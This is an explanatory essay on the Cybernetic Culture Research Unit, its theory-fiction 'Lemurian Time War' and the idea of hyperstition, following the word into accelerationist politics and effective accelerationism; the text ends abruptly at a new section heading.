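# "Lemurian Time War", hyperstition and effective accelerationism

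## The CCRU and the word "hyperstition", 1995 to 2004

"Lemurian Time War" is a short work of theory-fiction, philosophy written as a story, by the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective formed at Warwick University in England in 1995. The CCRU cast the American novelist William Burroughs as a fighter in an occult war over time, and used the story to explain "hyperstition", which the group loosely defined as "fictions that make themselves real". People who argue about artificial intelligence have taken up the word because some of them suspect that predictions about AI, hopeful or frightening, help produce the AI they describe. A user of LessWrong, an online forum central to the debate about AI risk, made the connection in a post titled *lemurian time war by ccru*. The post's example of a hyperstition is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people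 who knew it might exist and did not help build it.

### The unit at Warwick

Sadie Plant was a cultural theorist who had written her doctorate on the Situationists, a group of revolutionary artists and writers. In 1995 she moved from Birmingham University to Warwick, which offered her a research fellowship and the prospect of her own centre. Many of her Birmingham students came with her. The closest contemporary account of what followed is *Renegade Academia* (2009), which the music journalist Simon Reynolds reported in the late 1990s for an American magazine. The magazine never ran it, and Reynolds put it online a decade later. He describes a first year of reading groups, seminars and a combative journal, ending in a 1996 conference, Virtual Futures, at which DJ sets alternated with talks.

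Plant resigned in March 1997, before the university had finished the paperwork for the centre, and Warwick decided to wind it down. Nick Land, a lecturer in continental philosophy and Plant's main ally there, directed it for its last official year. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that no committee had ever approved the centre, so officially "CCRU didn't ever exist", even though students met in an office with its name on the door.

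The CCRU's members and the department disagreed about why it ended. The members believed their work had embarrassed the philosophers into closing the unit; Benjamin called the whole business "pedestrian". His account explains why the unit had no formal standing, but not why Land left. The department did not count Land's recent writing as philosophy when it assessed its publications. By the CCRU's account, the university also scheduled a seminar, at which Land was to explain the group's research, for the same time as the group's conference, Virotechnics, in October 1997, and he effectively had to give up his post to attend the conference. One philosopher had also objected to a CCRU student's thesis by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism. When Reynolds visited, he found seven people in their mid to late twenties working from an office above a Body Shop in nearby Leamington Spa.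 One of them was Mark Fisher, who later became a well-known cultural critic.

Plant did not go with them. She told Reynolds that she could not follow the group into numerical mysticism and disliked being cast as "the sensible, conservative one". Because Land led the later phase, readers often treat the CCRU as his project from the start. Peter Heft, who edited *Abstract Culture* (2024), a reissue of the group's pamphlets, argues against this. He quotes Nicholas Blincoe, who took a doctorate at Warwick in 1993 and recalls that the group felt "much more feminist and queer" than people now remember. The early pamphlets, which include essays on cyberfeminism and Afrofuturism, support this view.

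### What went into the mixture

Warwick had expected internet studies, but Plant and Land used "cybernetic" in an older sense, to refer to the science of feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in the 1940s. Negative feedback keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback amplifies a change until the system goes out of control. Wiener preferred stability. Plant and Land's 1992 essay "Cyberpositive" instead celebrated the tendency of markets to generate disorder and break down structures of control. They found support in the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose works include the two-volume *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*. Deleuze and Guattari had suggested in places that one should not slow such processes down but, as Plant put it, "encourage them to go fast as possible".

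Land pushed this furthest. He described capitalism as "an invasion from the future", a virus that an artificial intelligence sends back in time to create the conditions for its own assembly. Reynolds thought the idea read like the work of someone watching *The Terminator* on acid. Of the ideas in the group's early work, it is the closest to the later arguments about AI. It also already follows the pattern of hyperstition, in which something that does not yet exist helps to bring itself about.

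The rest came from fiction and magic. The group admired cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction of computer networks and decaying cities, and above all William Gibson's novels. They took ancient non-human beings and disturbances in time from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer of the 1920s and 1930s. Reynolds saw two charts on the office wall. One combined Lovecraft with the Tree of Life from Jewish mysticism. The other was a spiral of numbers, and the members explained its importance to him at length. He concluded that they sincerely believed in it.

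Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history who had argued with the group in public several times, made two complaints that apply to everything the CCRU wrote about hyperstition. She accused its members of "inevitabilism", arguing that if flows of capital drive history by themselves, nobody has to answer for the results. She also said that they borrowed terms from chaos theory as metaphors while denying that the terms were metaphors. "A lot of things are exciting, but is it true?" she asked Reynolds. In effect, the members replied by writing in a form to which that question is hard to apply.

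### Theory-fiction and the missing authors

A CCRU text often looks like scholarship. It may have footnotes, dates, archives and named experts, only some of whom are real. Land and his colleagues credited much of their thinking to Professor Barker, a character they had modelled on Arthur Conan Doyle's Professor Challenger, whom Deleuze and Guattari had already borrowed. When Reynolds called Barker imaginary, Land said the group would be "a bit reluctant" to use that word now, having learned "vastly more" from Barker than from supposedly real teachers.

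The group's argument behind the joke was that a concept has its effects whether or not the person who utters it exists, and that novelists and philosophers therefore do the same kind of work. Land told Reynolds that they treated Burroughs as no less important than any theorist, and that Marx "is obviously a science fiction writer". The form also appeared outside pamphlets. Fisher's *Flatline Constructs* (1999), a thesis for Warwick's philosophy department, has "Cybernetic Theory-Fiction" in its subtitle.

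The CCRU's mix of real and invented contributors makes its publications hard to check. In a mock review of one of them, the group listed the contributors and claimed to doubt that they existed. Two of those named were Steve Goodman, a member whom Reynolds had met, and Ron Eglash, who published a book on African mathematics the same year. A reader who believed the review would dismiss real people along with invented ones.

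Refusing individual authorship was part of the same practice. In *Communique One* (1998), a message to Reynolds, the CCRU declared that it had no "biographical attribution, or institutional dependency". The version Reynolds quoted describes the CCRU as using "Sadie Plant as a screen" and feeding on a "malfunctioning academic (Nick Land)". The version on the group's website omits both names and replaces Warwick with "a UK University". The foreword to the collected *Writings 1997-2003*, CCRU (2015), repeated that nobody is in a position "to accept attribution" for the work. "Lemurian Time War" therefore has no known individual author. Readers who attribute it to Land are guessing, though the guess is reasonable because he was leading the group by then.

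### Four parts of a definition

The CCRU explained hyperstition in several ways. In 2001 it told a French journalist that there is "no difference in principle between a universe, a religion, and a hoax", because all are practical fictions. Later writers repeat a four-part formula. The CCRU glossary states it in two sentences, and *Hyperstition* (Carstens, 2010) separates the parts and interprets each one.

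A hyperstition is, first, an "element of effective culture that makes itself real". "Effective" here means having effects. A story or an idea circulates, people change what they do because of it, and their actions produce the thing described. The group's example was cyberspace, Gibson's word for a shared world inside computers. The CCRU credited his novels with demonstrating how a fictional concept makes itself real. The example is fair, but the group offered no evidence of how much the novels contributed, and computer networks existed before Gibson wrote about them.

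The next phrase, a "fictional quantity" that works as a time-travelling device, can be read without any claim about physics. People who expect a future act on that expectation now, so a date that has not arrived can alter the years before it. The CCRU's favourite case was Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 turned into 00. Y2K also explains the word "quantity", because the group believed that calendars, currencies and number systems shape behaviour as much as stories do. Carstens prints "quality" instead, which loses the reference to numbers. On this reading, only a description of the future travels back in time, and that description was in the present all along. The group preferred to leave open whether something more was going on.

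The CCRU also called a hyperstition a "coincidence intensifier". People who believe an idea about the future notice events that fit it, much as people notice a word they have just learned. They tell one another about these events and sometimes arrange more of them, until the matches seem too many for chance. Psychology can account for most of this, but Land told Carstens in a 2009 interview, *Hyperstition: An Introduction*, that coincidences betray "an alien order of time". The interview offers no way to distinguish such a signal from the effects of ordinary selective attention.

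The last phrase is "a call to the Old Ones". In Lovecraft's stories, the Old Ones are ancient beings, indifferent to humanity, who are waiting to return. Carstens reads the phrase as the return of the irrational or monstrous into culture. Put more simply, people who release an idea may serve a process that they neither understand nor control. *Cybergothic Hyperstition* (1998), signed with the name Iris Carver, applies this thought to the internet, where older and older things seem to wake as commerce carries people in faster.

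Only the claim that ideas can become real through what people do can be tested with ordinary evidence, and it closely resembles what sociologists already called a self-fulfilling prophecy. The time travel is a striking way to describe expectation. The coincidences and the Old Ones add mood and suggest that nobody is in charge.

### Who coined the word, and when

Most accounts credit Land with coining the word in 1995. They rely heavily on Carstens, who wrote a doctoral thesis on hyperstition. An essay by Carstens cites Land, in a 1995 publication called the *Catacomic*, for all four parts of the definition, but also says that the CCRU coined the word. The online archive of 0rphan Drift, an art collective that worked closely with the group, calls Land "the originator of the term" on its page for a talk by Carstens, *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx* (2013). The two attributions are compatible,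 since Land belonged to a collective that would not say who had written what. "Lemurian Time War" instead traces the word to a 1940s club of Lovecraft readers, which the CCRU made up.

The year is less certain than the name. The CCRU dated its own start to October 1995, but 0rphan Drift had formed in late 1994 and Land was close to its artists before the CCRU started, so a publication in 1995 is possible. But the wording of the definition fits 1999 better. A CCRU glossary appeared in *Digital Hyperstition*, a special issue of the group's journal from spring 1999, as the publisher Urbanomic's description on Fonts In Use confirms. The glossary as later reprinted refers often to Lemuria, a lost continent that Victorian zoologists proposed and occultists adopted. The group said in 2001 that it had first made contact with Lemuria while producing *Syzygy*, a show with 0rphan Drift that ran in London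 from 26 February to 28 March 1999, according to 0rphan Drift's *Syzygy*.

Carstens's dates also need some caution. The same essay dates Land's "Meltdown" to 1995, but the CCRU printed it in winter 1997, though Land may well have circulated it earlier. The CCRU admits that some of its texts are lost, but a further collection, Penguin Random House's *CCRU Recursed*, draws on archives once thought lost, so firmer evidence may turn up. For now, 1995 is the traditional date, 1998 is the date on a surviving text, and the four-part wording most likely dates from 1999.

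### Dating "Lemurian Time War"

The surviving version of "Lemurian Time War" dates from 2000 or later, because one of its notes quotes a 2000 edition of Burroughs's last diaries. Earlier drafts may have existed, but the usual dating to the late 1990s is only roughly right. In the first footnote, the CCRU reports meeting its informant, "William Kaye", on 20 March 1999. Kaye is almost certainly an invention, but the date falls during the run of *Syzygy*, when the Lemurian material was new.

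In *The Book of Paths*, a companion piece from Urbanomic in the same fictional cycle, Kaye's papers reach the CCRU in January 2000 and the group investigates his claims about Burroughs in 2003. These dates are part of the fiction and prove little, but they suggest that somebody was still adding to the story. "Lemurian Time War" appeared in print in 2004. The CCRU archive page lists it under a book called *William Burroughs and the Global Order*, apparently an earlier title for *Retaking the Universe*, a collection of essays on Burroughs from Pluto Press. A Portuguese translation, *Guerra Temporal Lemuriana*, gives the pages as 274 to 291. It is safest to say that the text grew out of the spring of 1999 and took its present form between 2000 and 2004.

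### William Burroughs

Burroughs (1914–1997) made his name with *Naked Lunch* (1959), a novel with no continuous plot, which drew on his years of heroin addiction. He was living mostly in Paris and London around the time it appeared, when he and the painter Brion Gysin began to make cut-ups. They sliced pages of text into pieces and rearranged them to see what new sentences they could form. Burroughs also used a related method called the fold-in, in which he folded one page over another and read straight across the join. He considered this more than a literary device. He explained that if he folded page one into page one hundred and inserted the result as page ten, the reader at page ten would flash forward to page one hundred and back to page one. In *Mayan Caper*, available on the site RealityStudio, the narrator folds today's newspaper into yesterday's and calls it "traveling in time back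 to yesterday".

Burroughs held that words behave like a virus, living in people and copying themselves through them, and that those in power use words to fix in advance what others can think and do. He cut up texts to break that control. In *Ah Pook Is Here* he wondered whether a virus might be "simply a pictorial series like Egyptian glyphs that makes itself real". The last three words are almost exactly the CCRU's definition of hyperstition, and the group very probably took them from him. In "Lemurian Time War" it pretended that Burroughs had borrowed from the CCRU.

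## What "Lemurian Time War" says

The plot of "Lemurian Time War" depends on a real short story by Burroughs, which the CCRU wrote about as if it were evidence in an investigation. *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar* (Burroughs, 1987) appeared in April 1987 in *Omni*, an American magazine that mixed science with science fiction. In the story, a pirate named Captain Mission founds a free colony called Libertatia on Madagascar around 1700 and forbids his men to kill lemurs. He finds an ancient stone building in the jungle, befriends a lemur he names Ghost, and takes a local drug that gives him visions. Elsewhere, the custodians of the future meet in a "muted, ghostly room". They keep books that record everything that will ever happen, and Mission's colony threatens to change the record. Their agent, Bradly Martin, shoots a lemur and sets the local people against the settlers. Attackers wipe out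 the colony, and Mission's ship later sinks in a storm.

### Kaye's tale

The CCRU presents "Lemurian Time War" as the account of an informant, whom it calls William Kaye. It claims to have changed some details to protect him. Kaye has spent most of his life working in the private New York library of Peter Vysparov, a wealthy Russian occultist. He also holds a position in a secret organisation that he calls the Order or, after Burroughs, the Board. He admits to "paranoid-chronomaniac hallucination", and the CCRU doubts much of his account in footnotes. His central claim is that a story from 1987 shaped the career of a pirate who lived three centuries earlier.

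Vysparov meets Burroughs in Paris in the summer of 1958. Kaye believes the Order arranged the meeting. On 23 December Burroughs visits the library and finds, among the rare occult books, an old illustrated volume in Captain Mission's handwriting. It is *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar*, a book Burroughs has not yet written. He falls into a trance, sees himself as an old man, and remembers writing the book, "although it wasn't writing exactly", with antique tools that belonged to somebody else. He comes out of the trance convinced that the future already exists and that some alien power has caged human beings in time.

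In Kaye's version, Burroughs spends the next three decades trying to escape what he saw, first by using the cut-ups. In 1987 the memory returns. He visits a colony of lemurs at Duke University in North Carolina and writes the story for *Omni*.

The Board has long known about the old copy, which the library catalogued in 1789 but which contains the words "Now, in 1987". (Each date is the other with its last three digits reversed, which is unlikely to be an accident in a group so fond of numbers.) The Board exists to keep events in their proper order, so it cannot tolerate such a book. It decides to let Burroughs publish the text. Once a magazine has printed it as fiction by an ageing writer known for drugs and strangeness, the date will have an innocent explanation and nobody will take the contents seriously. The Board thinks it has contained the disturbance and starts to study the text as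 a prophecy of its victory.

Burroughs then expands the story into a short novel, *Ghost of Chance*, and changes the ending. Near its close he writes that human beings are finally finding their way home, "back to the little lemur people". The Board takes this to mean that the enemy has come back. Kaye, by now losing his mind, leaves the CCRU a scrap of paper on which he has written that "termination confuses itself with eddies of a latent spiral current".

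### Who composed the book?

Put in order, the events form a circle:

1. Around 1700, Mission sees a book called *The Ghost Lemurs of Madagascar* in a vision and copies it out.
2. His copy ends up in Vysparov's library.
3. In 1958 Burroughs reads the copy and remembers writing it in the future.
4. In 1987 Burroughs writes the story and *Omni* publishes it.
5. The story that Burroughs writes is the book that Mission saw in his vision.

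Each event has a cause, but nobody composes the book. Mission copied it, and Burroughs wrote down what he had already read. This is a bootstrap paradox, familiar from time-travel fiction, in which a thing exists only because it arrived from its own future. The CCRU does not try to solve it, but suggests that the two men jointly copied something older than the difference between creating and recording. Kaye calls them "anachronistic contemporaries", and a footnote raises the possibility that he means they are the same person.

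The CCRU had to add very little to get this result. In the *Omni* story, Mission already sits down with quill and parchment and sees "an old illustrated book with gilt edges", which carries the title of the story he is in. Burroughs may have meant this only as a dream image or a small joke about authorship. The CCRU supposed that the book was a real, physical object and worked out what would follow.

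### Loops, spirals and lemurs

In a closed loop, events return exactly to where they began. Whatever a time traveller does in the past was always part of it, so nothing can change. A spiral also comes round, but it misses its starting point, and the next turn differs from the last. The CCRU writes that spirals "always have loose ends", which lets them spread. The Board therefore tries to turn every spiral into a loop. It appears to succeed in 1987, when Burroughs publishes the story he had read, but it fails when he rewrites it.

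In a footnote, the CCRU discusses closed time-like curves, paths through space and time that lead back to their own beginning. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain them. If nature allows only this kind of time travel, the CCRU reasons, nobody needs a law against going back to kill one's grandmother, because the attempt would fail anyway. The Board's policing therefore makes sense only if loops can be broken.

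That is a fair inference within the story, but if 1700 happened only once, the book Mission copied had one ending, and nothing Burroughs did in the 1990s could give it another. A literal spiral requires either several histories or another kind of time in which the past can change. Otherwise, Burroughs wrote two books with different endings. The CCRU only hints at such a mechanism, with phrases such as "transcendental time anomaly".

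The lemurs also come from Burroughs. He imagined a "Lemur People" whose minds are "not oriented toward time and sequence and causality". They live on an island without predators and need no tools, so six minutes and sixty million years are the same to them. Humans carry time with them and impose it wherever they go. Burroughs used Madagascar's split from Africa as a symbol of this difference. The idea is false as zoology, but it gives opponents of a fixed timeline an ally that is indifferent to time.

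Burroughs wrote that "lemur" means "ghost" in the local language, and the CCRU added that the Romans called the restless dead *lemures*. The lost continent of Lemuria was first proposed to explain why similar fossils and animals turned up in both Africa and South Asia. Continental drift later explained this without any sunken land. Lemuria had thus passed from science into fiction, while the CCRU was interested in how fiction becomes real.

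### Fact and invention

Kaye, Vysparov and the library are invented. Urbanomic's companion piece continues the fiction by making Kaye a cataloguing director and giving him an "untimely death". The CCRU concedes that it found no evidence that Burroughs visited the United States in December 1958. The Board comes from the custodians in the *Omni* story, and Bradly Martin, whom Kaye describes as a living agent, is a character whose name Burroughs was already using in 1960.

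Some of the details that sound most like jokes are true. *Omni* did commission the story, and its editor recalled asking only that it "not be too sexual". *Ghost of Chance* is also a real book, which the Whitney Museum in New York issued in a limited edition in 1991. A general edition followed in 1995. The Kirkus review of the later edition describes a furious attack on human greed, full of extinctions and new diseases, with an appeal for money for lemurs at the end. The reviewer found the book's hopes "maybe not wholly lost". The CCRU took one consoling line from this bleak book and made it the climax of the war in its paper.

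"Lemurian Time War" also handles its quotations loosely. "Now, in 1987", the phrase that alarms the Board, opens an author's note that Burroughs added after the story, about the threat to real lemurs. If Mission copied the whole text, he also copied a request for donations to Duke University, including the postal code. In the *Omni* story, Burroughs dated the Lemur People back 60 million years. The CCRU cites the same pages but gives 160 million, the figure in *Ghost of Chance*, and then says in a footnote that Burroughs exaggerated. This may be carelessness or another joke.

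The evidence that Mission existed is weaker than the CCRU suggests when it writes that he "appears in historical record". The only source for him and his colony is the second volume of *A General History of the Pyrates*, published in the 1720s under the name of Captain Charles Johnson. Official letters of the period mention other pirate settlements on and around Madagascar but not this one, and historians now treat it as fiction. Some readers took Mission for a historical person, and novelists and political writers have drawn on him ever since.

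The date of the cut-ups is also wrong. Kaye says Burroughs was using them urgently in late 1958, right after the shock in the library. RealityStudio's *BATTLE INSTRUCTIONS by William S. Burroughs*, a review of cut-ups from 1960, gives the usual date for Gysin's discovery of the method as October 1959, ten months after the supposed visit. During the same period Gysin, a friend at Burroughs's hotel in Paris, gave him a book about Hassan i Sabbah, the medieval leader of the Assassins, whose reputed last words were "nothing is true, everything is permitted". Kaye treats both the technique and the motto, which Burroughs got from Gysin, as means of escape from a terrible vision.

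The CCRU also forged a history for the word "hyperstition". In its account, Vysparov founded a "Cthulhu Club", named after Lovecraft's sea monster, just after the Second World War, and its members debated the concept from the start. The CCRU's *Writings 1997-2003* (2015) includes the supposed evidence, letters dated 1949 between Vysparov and an anthropologist, Echidna Stillwell, who is also fictitious. On 7 May Vysparov introduces hyperstition as "a term we have coined", and asks of Lovecraft's fiction, "who writes, and who is written?" Stillwell replies, "We thought we were making it up", and suggests that the people she had studied were dictating it all along. Kaye takes Burroughs's remark about a virus that "makes itself real" as proof that Burroughs had learned from Vysparov. Anyone who believes this will think the concept is half a century older than it is.

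### The argument

Kaye's theory starts from the claim that reality consists of fictions, by which the CCRU means systems of signs consistent enough to shape what people perceive, feel and do. A calendar is a good example, and Burroughs had already used it in *The Mayan Caper*. He imagined Mayan priests who make up about two per cent of the population and rule the rest because they control the calendar. Farmers depend on them to know when to burn the brush before the rains. The narrator brings the priests down by shuffling the recordings that carry their orders, so that the order to burn comes late and the crop fails. The example also shows a limit of the claim, because a calendar can determine when people light the fire but not whether wet brush will burn.

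If signs shape conduct, writing acts on the world. The CCRU defines magic as "the use of signs to produce changes in reality", a milder claim than it sounds, since the definition also covers court orders and advertisements. The group thinks realist novels also act on the world, because they present the existing order as the only possible one. Kaye makes the much stronger claim that hostile powers had Burroughs classified as an experimental novelist to disarm him. No evidence could count against this claim, since any critic who calls Burroughs a novelist becomes part of the plot.

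The CCRU wanted to separate hyperstition from postmodernism, by which it meant the view that the difference between real and unreal is empty or does not matter. Users of hyperstition care about that difference because they want to know how real a fiction has become. The group called this "degrees of realization". The idea draws on Deleuze, who held that potentials are real before they become actual. A currency that one person has sketched on paper and a currency in which a state collects taxes are both conventions, but people can pay rent only with the second. The distinction is sound, though the CCRU suggests no way to measure the degrees. It similarly reads Hassan i Sabbah's motto, "Nothing is true", to mean that no single version of reality has authority, not that nothing is real.

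In his novel *The Western Lands*, Burroughs calls the opposite condition the One God Universe, or OGU. Its God has recorded everything in advance. He knows everything, so He has nothing to learn, and He can do nothing, because action needs opposition and He has none. He came to power by overthrowing a Magical Universe of many quarrelling gods, in which the outcome was still open. The CCRU found a theory of power in the novel. Christiansen (2020), in *The Future of Extinction*, also treats it as a work of thought, but draws from it an ethical lesson about widening our idea of who counts as human.

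On that theory, the OGU is a fiction that its rulers pass off as truth. They suppress rival stories as evil or delusional. They condemn the magic of words and also deny that it exists, which leaves them the only people free to use it. They tolerate novels because everyone agrees that novels do not matter, so a novelist can get dangerous ideas past them. This is a somewhat persuasive account of how rulers protect their authority, but they do not always need to disguise a fiction as truth. Most people know that money is a convention, for example, and still have to earn it.

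The OGU depends on belief, so the way out is what the CCRU calls positive unbelief, which means treating every account of reality as provisional and working with it anyway. Ordinary disbelief is not enough. In the *Writings*, the group calls it "merely the negative complement of belief" in a reply to Justine Morrison, an invented accuser who says that the group controlled her mind. Conspiracy theorists and sceptics both ask whether a story is true, while a person with positive unbelief asks what it can do. Martel (2021), in *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, similarly describes hyperstition as superstition that is aware of not being strictly true.

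Positive unbelief also explains the odd form of "Lemurian Time War". The footnotes keep casting doubt on Kaye, so readers have to use his story without trusting it. Engineers also rely on models they know to be inaccurate, but they drop a model when its predictions fail. The CCRU proposed no such test, so someone could hold on to a useless or harmful idea indefinitely and deny ever having believed it.

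### The literal and the ordinary reading

O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* describes a hyperstition as "a future vision thrown back to engineer its own history". Taken literally, this means that the future causes the past. The only evidence for that in "Lemurian Time War" is a fictional old book in a fictional library. Even Professor Templeton, the fictional expert whom the CCRU cites on time, says in the *Writings* that neither the self nor the body ever travels through time.

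On the ordinary reading, every cause comes before its effect, and people's current picture of the future changes what they do next. O'Sullivan quotes the political theorist Alex Williams, who describes hyperstitions as narratives that bring about their own reality "through the workings of feedback loops". In such a loop, some people act on a story, the results make it more believable, and more people act on it.

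Martel offers an even weaker account, in which ideas seem to have been "smuggled" out of the future because a technology, once it exists, seems to have been present already when people were only beginning to imagine it. Hindsight alone can produce this impression, even if the early imaginings had no influence. Anyone who claims that a story helped bring about what it described therefore has to rule out hindsight.

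The CCRU sometimes came close to the ordinary reading. Morrison believes in Project Monarch, a supposed secret programme of mind control. The group replied that belief in the programme does not create it, but "produces equivalent effects to those the reality of Project Monarch would produce". A person who is sure of being a victim may live as one. This is plausible, but it concedes a good deal, because a hyperstition is supposed to make what is believed real.

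Much of the argument still holds on the ordinary reading. Shared fictions shape how people behave, and writing changes the world when readers act on it. The degrees of realisation even become easier to apply, since one can count the people who act on an idea and look at what they have built. The OGU is still useful as a warning that people seldom try to change an arrangement they mistake for a law of nature, though nothing supports the claim that one programme runs the whole of reality. People can still use positive unbelief to work with forecasts, provided they also check them.

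The ordinary reading has no place for the fixed future or the book without an author. On this reading, somebody described the future, and other people can ask who it was and what they wanted. The description need not come true, because people may ignore it or work against it. For example, in the note that so alarmed the Board, Burroughs warned that the lemurs of Madagascar might be gone within a hundred years and gave an address for donations. He described that future in the hope that his readers would prevent it.

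## From the CCRU to e/acc, 2004 to 2026

In the 2009 interview, five years after "Lemurian Time War" appeared in print, Land explained hyperstition without lemurs, pirates or Burroughs. Carstens asked him for a version that an academic supervisor could understand, and Land called hyperstition "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component" and described it as an experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. He said that a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps to make itself real by existing as an idea.

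His main example was the economy. When people are confident they spend and invest, business improves, and their confidence turns out to have been justified. Fear is self-fulfilling in the same way. Land also returned to cyberspace, and this time he gave a mechanism, saying that the fiction had helped to attract the investment that built the technology. A historian could check that, though Land gave no figures. His third example, Jerusalem, shows where the definition overreaches. Believers who treated the city as holy devoted effort to it for centuries, and so gave it the special place in world history that they had claimed for it. Land concluded that hyperstition can "transmute lies into truths", but the believers' effort could only make Jerusalem important and could not make it holy.

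Land still invoked the Old Ones later in the interview. He said that beliefs condense into realities only from the human perspective, and that from the Old Ones' perspective human minds are "mere incubators" for things that intrude on history. People who borrowed his definition could keep the idea that beliefs become real and leave out the Old Ones.

Land also told Carstens that capitalism is hyperstition at its most intense, because it turns speculation into a force in world history. For example, an investor who backs a company because of its promises gives it the money to fulfil them. This fitted Land's older view that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, which uses prices and profits to gather information and redirect effort with nobody in charge, much as a learning program adjusts itself. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022,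 took up both the word "hyperstition" and this view of capitalism. The movement's founder credited Land with the view, but it is less certain how the word reached him.

### The left tries to take it over

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism". According to Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013), Noys used it for a group of French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to crash through capitalism's limits by turning it against itself. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), the blogger Colquhoun, writing as Xenogothic, recalls that a circle of left-wing bloggers around 2008 found Land's account of capitalism accurate but disliked his conclusions and wanted to prove him wrong.

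Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek made the best-known attempt in 2013, in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*. They credited Land with seeing most sharply how capitalism speeds things up. In his vision, they wrote, humanity is "mere drag to an abstract planetary intelligence" that builds itself out of the remains of earlier civilisations. But they objected that Land confused speed with acceleration. Capitalism, they argued, moves fast within fixed limits, so it produces endless versions of the same gadgets, whereas real acceleration would also involve choosing a direction. They wanted the left to take over existing technology and use it for planning, and they admired Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to manage an economy by computer. Land answered at length, and Monoskop, an online archive, lists seven of his blog posts about the manifesto from February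 and March 2014.

Their quarrel was about capital, but the word "hyperstition" stayed in use. O'Sullivan's *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* confirms that Williams made self-realising fiction one of his proposals for an accelerationist art and named the CCRU as the source. The Quietus' *Real And Unconstrained Utopias* later suggested that Srnicek and Williams's book *Inventing the Future* was an attempt at a left-wing hyperstition.

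Avanessian and Hennig, in *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, tried to take the concept away from Land. They started from his 2009 definition, which they quoted, and sorted hyperstitions by their effects. Reactionary ones spread fear or panic, while emancipatory ones "build confidence and cohesion". Land had said hyperstition hastens chaos and dissolution. They replied that when large hierarchies break up, people can steer what replaces them. They also rejected the CCRU's anonymity and thought a hyperstition might even have to be personal "for ethical reasons". This partly answers Judith Williamson's old complaint that nobody is responsible for anything in the CCRU's version of history.

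Their examples are weaker than their argument. One is the Carbon Liberation Front, a joke by the theorist McKenzie Wark about an organisation that wants to free carbon from its prison underground. Avanessian and Hennig describe the Front as destroying the ozone layer, which is a different problem caused by different gases. The story is also a warning, so the people who tell it don't want it to come true. Avanessian and Hennig saw that the left needed something more positive and offered a film, *Hyperstition* (2016), which Avanessian had made with Christopher Roth. In it, a man in 2026 reconstructs a lost film about a Berlin summer school of 2014. He explains that the school now survives mainly through the film, so the fiction has reorganised its own past. Even if that is right, the fiction changed only how people remember the school.

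Srnicek and Williams had called hyperstitions "heuristic fictions", roughly, stories that are useful to think with. Avanessian and Hennig found this too weak because it did not explain how such stories influence events. Their own test for a progressive hyperstition is whether reality changes in an emancipatory way. This test works only in hindsight, so it is little help to anyone deciding which story to spread.

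By then Land had moved further from the left. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a series of essays against democracy and equality that became a central text of neoreaction, a movement whose members want states to be run like companies. Anyone who used his vocabulary after that had to decide how much of his politics to accept.

### A joke label

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" (e/acc). The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes his description of e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", along with some of the replies. Several people asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism was now just a buzzword.

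The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. The founders explained the name in a Twitter conversation in early 2023, preserved in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Jezos said they had "decided to troll them a bit", and thought that a user called Zesty had come up with the name. His co-founder, known only as bayeslord, called it "a joke label". He said they had been too busy to write long rebuttals for LessWrong, and that keeping the principles short turned out to give critics less to attack.

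Neither man presented e/acc as a continuation of the CCRU. Bayeslord mentioned earlier versions of accelerationism mainly as a source of bad press. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who joined the conversation, said that most accelerationists wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and economic growth. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos agreed that it was.

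### Land in a footnote

The debt to Land appears in the movement's main founding text, from July 2022. Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, rests the case for acceleration on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs and uses more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
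2. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
3. Life, evolution and intelligence are all cases of this process.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is "hence a form of intelligence".
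5. People should speed this process up, and regulators should leave it alone.

In a footnote to the fourth step, Beff writes that Nick Land also emphasised this view of capitalism in his "original founding text for accelerationism", but he does not say which text he means. The word "hyperstition" does not appear in the post.

The physics supports less than Beff took from it. The second step appeals to a family of results about systems that are far from equilibrium. In a simple case, for a process in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the relation is

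P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat the process releases and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to run backwards. But this compares a process with its own reversal. It does not compare one possible civilisation with another, and it does not say that the more energy-hungry of the two is more likely. England's hypothesis goes further than the equation, and Beff's application of it to economies goes much further than England's.

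The case against regulation relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Beff inferred that rules which reduce variety slow progress. That may often be true of markets, but the theorem assumes a surviving population, and people who fear advanced AI worry that humanity may not survive.

Even if the physics were right, we could not infer from it what people should want. A commenter on the post made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" (Beff's phrase) that her nutrients return to the soil.

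Andreessen acknowledged Land's influence more publicly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which credits Land with the idea of the "techno-capital machine" and names him again in a closing list of patron saints of techno-optimism. The list also includes Beff Jezos, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) mentions. By the end of 2023, e/acc's founder and its most powerful supporter had both acknowledged Land in writing for his account of capitalism.

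### How Verdon uses the word

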